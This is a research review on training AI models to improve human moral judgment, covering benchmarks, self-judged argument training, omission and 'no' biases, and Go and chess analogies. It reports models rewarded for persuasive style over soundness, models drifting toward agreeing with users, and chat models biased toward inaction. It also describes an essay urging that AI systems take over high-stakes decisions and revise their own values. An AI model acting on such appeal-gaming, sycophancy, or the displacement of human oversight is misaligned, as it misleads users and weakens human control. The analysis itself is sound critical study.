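This reply makes it hard to read the original scores as a failure. *MoReBench* itself supports the reply, since the experts' own good analyses scored little more than half, though these were only about 500 words long and longer answers can cover more points. The new results may be too generous, however. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, captured 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored about as well as the leading models on the rewritten rubrics. Either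 recognizing moral considerations takes little capability, or the test has become too easy to separate good from adequate reasoning. Zhu and Lazar also accept that a checklist measures what a model knows, not how well it organizes that knowledge into an argument.

The captured points show that models have learned the considerations philosophers use, so training can draw on them to extend those philosophers' values. To correct its teachers, a model first needs extra points like these, because it can't change their minds with considerations they have already weighed. Nobody tested whether any of the extra points should have changed a philosopher's mind.

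### Rewarding a model for meeting the checklist

A rubric can also serve as a reward. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used *MoReBench* to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Because scoring every training answer with GPT-5 was too expensive, they trained a much smaller model to copy its decisions about whether an answer met each point in the rubric. The smaller model's decisions matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on the main benchmark and 69% of the time on a part that tests reasoning within a given moral theory.

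The best training method raised the two models' scores from 0.37 to 0.67 and from 0.44 to 0.69. Zhang and colleagues had expected methods that preserve a variety of good answers to work better on moral questions, but such methods did worse. High-scoring moral answers were more alike than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems.

In their example, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. They sampled two answers from each of three trained models. All six answers described the situation, listed the pros and cons of a positive and an honest review, and recommended the same compromise of writing a tactful but honest review and contacting the brand privately.

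That is decent advice, and a good compromise may be the best answer to this case. But the checklists were meant to allow more than one conclusion, and training on them produced a single template. An answer that names everyone affected, sets out both sides and ends with practical steps will satisfy many items on almost any checklist. The models may have learned the layout of a good moral analysis more than the reasoning behind it.

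### A model that judges its own arguments

If good arguments lead to good judgments, one could reward a model for arguing well and let better verdicts follow, with no labelled verdicts at all. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with Gemma-4 4B, a small open model. The procedure had five steps:

1. A larger model extracted dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic program kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.
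2. The researchers combined each dilemma with each of five ethical theories, which gave 780 prompts.
3. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt.
4. The same model compared every pair of arguments, in both orders, and picked the better one. If its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.
5. Training made the winning kinds of argument more likely. It included a penalty for answers longer than the others in their group.

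The judge model predicted people's preferences reasonably well. It reached a stable choice on about two thirds of 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, and 78.5% of those choices matched people's preference. The match rate was 93.3% where people's preference was strongest.

The researchers then tested the trained model on material it had not seen:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
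| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the assumptions in a user's account | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it did not improve the model's moral judgment. If a model sides with each person in a conflict in turn, at least one of its answers is almost certainly wrong, whoever is right. Training barely changed how often the model did this, and its accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 percentage points.

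The verdict changes caused by reordering were real mistakes, because the order of two options can't matter morally. But a model can eliminate them by making the same choice both times, even if that choice is always the crueller one. Consistency was also easy to get without training. Four selected worked examples in the prompt reduced the original model's reversals to 2.1%, and even randomly chosen examples reduced them to 4.3%. With the selected examples, the model also sided with narrators less often (26.8%), but it accepted users' assumptions in 29% of cases.

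### How an argument sounds

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their reward moved the model's answers towards the same style across all five ethical theories. The model used "must" and "should" far more often, and "because", "though" and "even if" less often. Its sentences became shorter and simpler. Of the stylistic features that changed consistently, the reward favoured words like "must" the most.

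The judge saw only the text of two arguments. One can think of its score for an argument as

score = soundness + appeal,

where appeal includes everything that makes an argument seem better without making it sounder. Training raises the sum, so it rewards the model for an increase in either part. The eight competing arguments applied the same theory to the same dilemma, and may have differed little in soundness. In that case, small differences in tone would have decided many of the comparisons. This is the problem of shared error again, with the judge's taste in arguments in place of the judges' moral bias.

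Nothing else in the training could separate the two parts. The logic program checked that two duties conflicted but could not express that one outweighed the other. Agreement with human ratings did not help either, because people can rate an argument highly even when its conclusion is false.

A style that favours firm conclusions may also explain why the model accepted more of what users told it. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. They warn that such a model could write persuasive justifications for a verdict someone had already chosen.

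The study used only one small model, which judged its own arguments, and ran each version of the training only once. A larger or independent judge might do better, but the researchers did not train against one. The basic result recurred when they replaced the novels with synthetic dilemmas and when they let training shape the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. In both variants, the model sided with narrators somewhat more often than in the main experiment.

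Similar evidence exists for models that had only ordinary training. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, sorted more than 600 answers by 13 models into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of human reasoning. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have picked up the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it.

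The high stages alone don't prove that. A model trained on a lot of philosophy could argue from universal principles because it understands them. Better evidence comes from some mid-sized models whose choices didn't match their justifications. For example, a model might argue from principle but choose the action that fits convention. In most models, choices and justifications broadly matched.

Of these experiments, the self-judged tournament comes closest to testing whether arguments can correct a model's values, because the model's own arguments supplied the training signal and no teacher's verdicts constrained it. The result is evidence against the idea that rewarding good arguments is enough. It leaves open whether arguments can correct a model's values when something other than their appeal decides which ones win.

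### Letting arguments change a model's values

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for correction. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay proposes that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that these systems should consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result.

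The argument starts from the fact that practically every past society tortured prisoners, waged needless wars or oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first without serious moral errors. AI systems that preserved our current values would preserve our errors too. Values also change over long periods whatever anyone does, and without reflection the values that spread best will survive, whether or not they are right.

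The author's example is the suffering of wild animals, who make up most of the world's sentient beings. The author believes people ignore it mainly because they have never thought about it. If so, collecting more of people's judgments would not help, but an argument might.

The essay does not assume that moral facts exist. If there are none, it proposes that AI systems act on a compromise between the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would end up with one theory and the rest with two others, each theory would get a share of the votes in an imaginary parliament.

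A reflecting system could reason its way to something terrible, so the author would hand over decisions only after strong evidence that the system isn't hiding other motives, has made good decisions when less was at stake, and is good at philosophy. To check its philosophical ability, one could ask professional philosophers whether it is better than the best human philosophers, or build benchmarks. The author concedes that ethics doesn't seem verifiable in the way many other subjects are, but thinks the odds of eventually building AI systems that can answer the hard questions are "decent".

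The history is a good reason to want correction. Whether training on arguments would provide it depends on the proposed checks, which share a weakness with the DeepMind experiment. Philosophers would judge the arguments, so a system trained to impress them could learn which arguments they find persuasive rather than which are correct. They would also bring biases, including the sensitivity to order and wording that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found. A benchmark like *MoReBench* would not settle the question either, because it is designed to give similar scores to good arguments for opposite conclusions.

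Many moral errors rest on a false premise or an invalid step, which philosophers can still catch. They can also recognize a consideration they had overlooked. If people neglect wild animals because the question never occurred to them, they can assess it for themselves once a model raises it, without having to trust the model's conclusion. The author wants to go further and let the system act, partly because most people would probably ignore its advice, but that requires its conclusions to be right.

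## Whether trained models reproduce human moral biases

If a model trained to predict human moral verdicts learns its judges' errors, then a model that fits its labels well should share the biases of the people who supplied them, at about the same strength, and have no others. Researchers have given language models many of the tests that psychologists use to find biases in people. The models share some human biases, show others more strongly than people do, and have at least one that people largely lack.

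Most of these tests used general chat models, which learn from books, websites and people's ratings of their answers as well as from moral verdicts. Delphi is closer to the model the argument describes, because its last stage of training consisted of moral verdicts.

### Delphi's moral outlook

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi three questionnaires that psychologists use to describe people's moral views. Delphi could only classify a statement as good, bad or neutral, so they broke most questions into several short statements and combined the results.

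On one questionnaire, Delphi gave most weight to individual rights and freedom, less to religion and purity, and least to community. On a second, it ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. On a third, which measures utilitarian views, it agreed with every item that counts all people's welfare equally and with none that permits harming someone for a greater good.

Earlier surveys found roughly this outlook among young, liberal, highly educated people in the West, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi mirrors the group that supplied most of its labels. The datasets did not record the annotators' politics, so Fraser and colleagues inferred it from research on the website many annotators worked through. They also lacked the annotators' own answers to the questionnaires, so they compared Delphi with published findings about such groups. The study therefore shows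 that Delphi's views match its annotators' in general direction, but not whether they are as strong.

Delphi also treated harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. It labeled torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds as wrong, but classed refusing to do so as neutral, with the comment "It's expected." Like many people, it approved of diverting a runaway streetcar from five workers to one, but disapproved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it.

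In other tests, Delphi was harsher than people. Psychologists had written 16 short stories about odd but not immoral behaviour, such as putting ketchup all over a Caesar salad. People rated the salad story 0.2 on average, on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, but Delphi called 11 of the 16 acts "wrong", including the one with the salad. It also condemned all five acts in a set of disgusting but harmless stories, such as a family eating their dog after a car had killed it. Fraser and colleagues had expected it to accept these, because people who care mainly about autonomy and harm usually do.

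The labels may explain part of this. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included etiquette and other social norms in the Norm Bank, citing psychologists who doubt that there is a coherent distinction between moral rules and conventions. Delphi may have learned its annotators' answers to a broader question than the one the psychologists asked.

The Delphi team's audit also does not show where the model's errors about people's rights came from, because the team compared the model's answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not with crowdworkers' answers to the same statements. Further training on crowdworkers' corrections nearly halved the errors, which suggests that crowdworkers did not hold some of these mistaken views when asked directly.

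### Blaming driverless cars

People tend to blame a machine more than a human driver for the same accident. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do too. They wrote a new story in which a supermarket's driver swerves to avoid another car, loses control and kills a pedestrian, and a second version in which a fully automated vehicle does the same. They asked 259 people in China and the two models to rate how much blame was due on a scale from 1 to 10, and treated each new chat with a model as a separate participant.

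| | Blame for the human driver | Blame for the automated system and its manufacturer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |

All three gaps go in the same direction, and GPT-4's is about twice as large as people's. Psychologists often divide such a gap by the spread of the answers, which gives 0.59 for people and 3.05 for GPT-4. GPT-4 looks about five times as biased by this measure, in large part because its answers varied far less from chat to chat than people's did.

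In an earlier story about a partly automated car, the gap was 0.50 points for people and 0.71 for GPT-4, while GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference. So GPT-4, the more capable model, showed the bias more consistently.

Chu and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 simply copied people, partly because the models can't have seen people's answers to a new story. In most of the accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree, both models rated the driverless car's action as less intentional than the human driver's, whereas Americans had rated it as more intentional. The models also gave different reasons from the ones psychologists have proposed for people.

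Testing a model on a new story rules out memorized answers, but a model trained to predict verdicts can judge new stories without them. Delphi, for example, generalized to situations its annotators had never judged. A model that learned people's verdicts but not their reasons might well reach those verdicts for different reasons.

The extra blame may not be an error. Chu and colleagues point out that people could reasonably hold an advanced technology to a higher standard. The question about the automated vehicle also included its manufacturer, and a company that sells a car that can't handle a sudden swerve may deserve more blame than a driver who had a moment to react.

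### One dilemma in four wordings

A single question can't measure omission bias. If a model answers "no" when asked whether to pull a lever, the answer may reflect a preference for inaction, an objection to killing, or a tendency to answer "no". Researchers can separate these explanations by asking about the same dilemma in different ways.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a person who has an important call and a roommate with a serious problem. In one version the person is already on the call, and in the other the person is sitting with the roommate before the call starts. In each version, researchers can ask about either choice, which makes four questions. The table shows how three imaginary people would answer them.

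| Situation | Question | Always puts the roommate first | Always prefers to change nothing | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate | Do you leave to join the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who always says "no" is certainly making a mistake, because they recommend both staying on the call and leaving it. A preference for changing nothing is less clearly a mistake. Walking out of a call may be ruder than missing its start, and someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it will expect the starting point to matter in some dilemmas.

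### Stronger omission bias and a habit of saying "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people and models on moral dilemmas in four studies, reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In the first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

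Thirteen of the dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, for example whether to allow medically assisted suicide. People have an omission bias, which *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) confirmed by repeating a 1991 experiment. The models' bias was stronger than people's, and they usually recommended doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

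The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, for example whether to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people, but mainly when altruism meant doing nothing. According to 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job that one hates but that helps many people.

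In the preregistered second study, 474 people and the models judged dilemmas reworded into logically equivalent versions. The models again showed a stronger omission bias than people did. Most of the models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

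The third study, also registered in advance, found both biases again with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

The fourth study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one trained further as a chatbot, and one, Centaur, trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and "no" biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from training models for chat, though this evidence covers only one family of models.

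These results do not fit a simple account in which models inherit their biases from human verdicts, because a model can't have copied the tendency to answer "no" from verdicts that don't contain it. Of the three models, Centaur is the closest to a verdict predictor, because it was further trained to predict participants' answers in experiments. Its lack of strong biases is what we would expect from the argument if the participants' own biases were mild.

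People still influenced the chatbot, because developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases. Someone who rates one answer at a time can't see that the model would have given the opposite advice if the question had been worded differently, and a cautious "no" may look sensible each time. Training on these ratings can therefore give a model a bias that people's own moral judgments don't have.

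### How a copied bias can grow

A model can exaggerate a bias that it learned from people's verdicts. Suppose 60% of people who are already on the call would stay on it, and 60% of people who are already with the roommate would stay there. The share choosing the call is then 60% among people who start on the call and 40% among people who start with the roommate, a shift of 20 percentage points. A predictor that fits these verdicts as well as possible assigns the same probabilities to choosing the call, so it reproduces the shift without exaggerating it.

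A model that always gives the most likely answer recommends staying put both times, and its choice shifts by 100 points even though as few as 20% of people would have changed theirs. Large models tend to give nearly the same answer every time to Moral Machine dilemmas on which people split, so this tendency may account for some of the exaggeration in other tests.

Making models choose between two options probably doesn't account for all of their extra bias. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that models were more biased than people when judging competence from faces, and the difference remained when the models rated faces on a nine-point scale. GPT-4's extra blame for driverless cars also appeared when it answered on a scale.

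### Omission bias in larger and newer models

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested more models on 218 dilemmas with two versions each. In the first version of one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word. The question is whether the driver will tell the friend to do it. In the other version, the friend is about to kill the deer unless the driver objects, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend.

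Answering "no" to both questions leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. They count "yes" to both as a bias towards action, and one "yes" and one "no" as a consistent preference for one outcome.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55% | 1% | 44% |
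| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |

Lee and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in three families, and the larger model had less omission bias in each. They don't treat this as a general law, because the models may also differ in their training. Gemini 2.0 Flash had little omission bias but was the most biased towards action. None of these models is among the most capable of late 2026, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in the strongest models.

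The percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose difficult ones. They had a language model answer from the viewpoints of five ethical theories, and kept the dilemmas on which some of the theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average rate of omission bias for their eight main models was 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the larger pool. They did not test people, so the study doesn't show whether any model was more biased than people are.

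The study also can't separate omission bias from a habit of saying "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions, as in the first and third rows of the roommate table. Adding the question "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help, because there "yes" means inaction.

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce omission bias with different prompts. Asking the models to think step by step cut the average rate of omission bias from 30% to 14%. But the models also answered "yes" to both questions more often, 14% of the time instead of 6%, so the share of consistent answers rose only from 64% to 72%. Asking the models to give a tentative answer, argue for the opposite and then decide raised omission bias to 40%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that first chooses inaction then finds reasons for it.

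Reducing a model's omission bias does not always improve its judgment. When the researchers asked the largest Llama model to state a moral principle before answering, its omission bias fell from 11% to 1%, but its bias towards action rose from 5% to 19%, and its answers became slightly less consistent overall. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes a similar point about biases in general, arguing that some human shortcuts work well in many circumstances.

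A test that uses only one wording is easy to misread. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, advised pulling the lever in the trolley problem in 99.2% of 1,000 requests, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. For pushing a man off a footbridge, the figures were 40.1% and 0%. In both cases, answering "yes" means both acting and saving more lives, so the difference could reflect a more utilitarian outlook, less omission bias, or less of a tendency to say "no".

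If models had to inherit omission bias from people, the bias should not shrink as models grow. Li and Cai's theory of weak supervisors implies the same, because a student that can represent more of its teachers' errors keeps more of them. The decrease in the three families is therefore evidence that the bias is not inevitable. But the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on driverless cars went in the other direction, and none of these models learned mainly from verdicts that contained the bias.

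### Similar verdicts, different influences

A model can agree with people about a dilemma but respond differently when the details change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 22 models and 132 people. They took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and varied them by stressing the benefits of breaking it, describing someone's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a relative. For example, someone who wouldn't smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child.

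Adding a family tie to a dilemma raised the share of people who chose to break the rule by about 12 percentage points, vivid suffering by 11 and stated benefits by 8. Most models instead responded most strongly to stated benefits. Models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the added details as people did. The human survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so the exact figures are uncertain.

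The models' weaker response to family ties might be an improvement if favouring relatives is a bias, or a defect if people have special duties to their families. Either way, the models matched people's verdicts on simple cases but did not reproduce their pattern of exceptions.

Models also differ from one another. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas involving characteristics that discrimination law typically protects. Every model was biased, but the groups favoured varied by model and by dilemma. If all nine were copying one widespread human prejudice, their biases should be more alike. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which adapts the utilitarian questionnaire that Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi, found that the preferences of 15 models differed from those of both the public and moral philosophers.

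Some apparent moral biases may only be reactions to the format of a question. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' verdicts. They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models do not hold up. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with 37% expected by chance. Neither result is evidence about a model's moral views, but if a test always lists the harmless option first, a habit of choosing the first option could look like caution.

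### A direct test

To test the argument directly, researchers would need a model trained on verdicts from judges whose biases they had already measured. They could proceed like this:

1. Write dilemmas in the four forms used for the roommate, and randomly assign each judge to one form of each dilemma. The differences between the groups measure the judges' biases.
2. Measure the same biases in a model that has learned to predict text but has had no training as a chatbot.
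3. Train one copy of the model on the judges' verdicts. Train another on the same verdicts after adjusting them so that all four forms of a dilemma favour each outcome equally often.
4. Test both copies on new dilemmas, and repeat the experiment with larger models and more verdicts.

Suppose the judges' choices shift by 20 percentage points when the starting point changes, and the model's choices shift by 5 points before training. If the argument is right, the first copy's shift should approach 20 points as the model and the data grow, while the second copy's should approach zero. A model that started with a 60-point shift and was trained like the first copy should drop to about 20. If models instead generalize beyond the errors in the judgments they learn from, the first copy should stay well below 20 points even with plenty of data, while still matching the judges on ordinary cases.

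Omission bias is a difficult test case because people disagree about whether it is an error. Researchers could also plant a mistake in the training data that nobody would defend, such as rating an act one point more harshly whenever the person in the story is left-handed. They could then test whether larger models learn the mistake more fully and whether they apply it to kinds of story they weren't trained on. A model might still learn omission bias more easily than a rule about left-handed people, because human writing already contains many examples of omission bias.

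## Superhuman game play and the missing test of moral correctness

A model that starts out with its teachers' biases could still improve on them later. The program that beat the world's best Go players began by imitating human moves, which raises the question of whether machines could surpass people in ethics the same way. *Supervised learning and self-modeling*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, asks how to get "superhuman" ethical answers from GPT-3, which by default answers much like the average of its training text. The designers of Go programs solved a similar problem by using wins and losses to improve play, but ethics may have no comparable test of correctness.

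### From imitating experts to winning games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and compete to surround territory. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how DeepMind built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board. They worked in four stages:

1. They trained a network to predict strong players' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. Training made the player's actual move more probable, just as training a verdict predictor makes the judge's label more probable. The network predicted 57.0% of moves in held-out positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.
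2. They copied this network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. When it won, training made its moves in that game more probable. When it lost, training made them less probable.
3. They trained another network to predict who would win from a given position, using 30 million positions from games of self-play.
4. They combined the networks with a search that looks ahead at promising moves and estimates where each one leads.

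Silver and colleagues describe the self-play stage as moving the network towards "the correct goal of winning games". After self-play, the network won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had the same structure. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. An earlier network that had learned only to predict moves won 11%.

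Imitation still contributed a lot. Small gains in predicting experts' moves led to large gains in playing strength. In the finished program, the imitating network was better than the improved one at suggesting moves for the search to explore, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. Someone who hopes for better-than-human moral judgment can therefore reasonably start from human verdicts. But the improvement over the experts came from learning who won each game, which is information that imitation doesn't use.

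### The better predictor that lost

In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which knew the rules and began by playing at random. Before each move, it simulated 1,600 ways the game might continue. This search usually found a better move than the network's first guess, so the search's choices could serve as training labels. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the penalty for each position was

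(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and v is the network's prediction of that result. For each possible move, π is the probability the search gave it and p is the probability the network gave it. The first part trains the network's evaluations, which guide the search, to match the results of real games. The second part is the same cross-entropy penalty that developers use for moral verdicts, but the labels come from the program's own search instead of from people.

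After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic algorithm but began its training on human games. That match doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because Master also used hand-designed features.

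For a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games, then tested how well each network predicted professionals' moves.

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% |

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves best, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first day of training. A test of agreement with professionals would therefore have ranked the weaker player first, much as the benchmark in the 1,000-case example ranked the flawless moral judge last. Not every disagreement was a professional's mistake, because a position may have several equally good moves.

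AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later played previously unknown variations more often. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The method also worked for other games whose rules the researchers could supply. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that a more general version, AlphaZero, learned chess from the rules alone. In 100 games against the leading program Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

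### A chess program that learned to play like people

Maia is a chess program with a network like AlphaZero's, but it is trained to predict the move a human will play instead of to find the best one. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They trained nine versions for rating levels from about 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million lichess.org games between players of similar strength.

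The versions of Maia that McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared predicted about 51% to 53% of the moves of players near the level each was trained on. The most accurate version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, predicted 46%, and Stockfish predicted 41%. According to McIlroy-Young and colleagues, Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength in 12 million games of self-play. Maia used the same number of games to learn how players of a given level move.

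Looking ahead helps a program play well, but it made Maia's predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes. No model predicts mistakes as well as it predicts good moves, and *Maia-2* (2024), which describes Maia's successor, suggests this is because bad moves are more random. Maia can learn the mistakes that players of a certain strength tend to share, which are similar to the shared errors in moral labels, but it can't learn a slip that one player makes once.

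McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a network to predict when a player was about to blunder. They could not identify blunders from the players' choices, so they used Stockfish and counted any move that lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A researcher who wanted to label the errors in a set of moral verdicts would have no equivalent of Stockfish.

### What makes a verifier useful

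AlphaGo Zero and Maia differ mainly in where their labels come from. AlphaGo Zero's come from the rules of Go, which determine who won each finished game. The rules are a verifier, a procedure that scores an answer as right or wrong without using human opinion about it.

People can still design a verifier. People invented Go, and DeepMind had to choose a scoring rule that gives a definite result for any final position, because the usual scoring methods are not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their borders. After that, nobody's opinion affected the result of a game.

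A verifier is useful for training if it has these properties:

- It is independent of whoever produced the answers, so it doesn't share their mistakes.
- It is cheap enough to use a great many times. The result of a Go game gives no credit to particular moves, so a program needs a large number of games to work out which moves helped.
- It is hard to fool, so that the answers that pass are correct and don't just look correct.

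The last property matters most when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and its developers reward every attempt that passes a test. If the test accepts all correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, about ten wrong answers pass for each correct one, so training mostly rewards mistakes. If it instead accepts only one wrong answer in 10,000, about 91% of the answers that pass are correct. Moral reform may be similar. Most departures from verdicts that nearly everyone shares are probably mistakes and a few are improvements, so a lenient test would mostly accept mistakes.

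### A proof that nobody had to read

Mathematics has an excellent verifier. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), so mathematicians could hardly have reviewed the proof by reading it.

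The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. They confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared what it proves with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
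4. Every step is valid. Several programs checked this, including some that outside contributors had written in other programming languages.

These checks were hard to fool. The checking programs worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. Two of them have been proved unable to accept a false proof, given the usual assumptions of set theory. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which an independently written program examined about 1.5 million declarations and found no errors.

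On the day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a human-written proof of the same hypothesis. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Even if they had found none, the draft might still have contained a mistake.

Checking Alpöge's proof required human judgment at one point, when experts had to agree that the formal statement expressed the right conjecture. In ethics this step would be much harder. Given the premises that wealth must not affect who gets a kidney and that a certain waiting list favours rich patients, Lean could confirm that the list breaks the rule. But it would also confirm a valid argument from the premise that nobles matter more than peasants. Alpöge's main theorems rest on only three standard axioms, which mathematicians widely accept, but people have no comparable list of moral axioms.

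### Tasks without a verifier

AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the magazine it was no surprise that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He was not doubting AI's abilities in general, since *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI a transformative technology.

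Skills learned on checkable tasks might carry over to moral questions, since both require careful reasoning. The evidence so far is mixed at best. Newsroom America describes new tests in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and their scores on *MoReBench* had little relation to their ability in mathematics.

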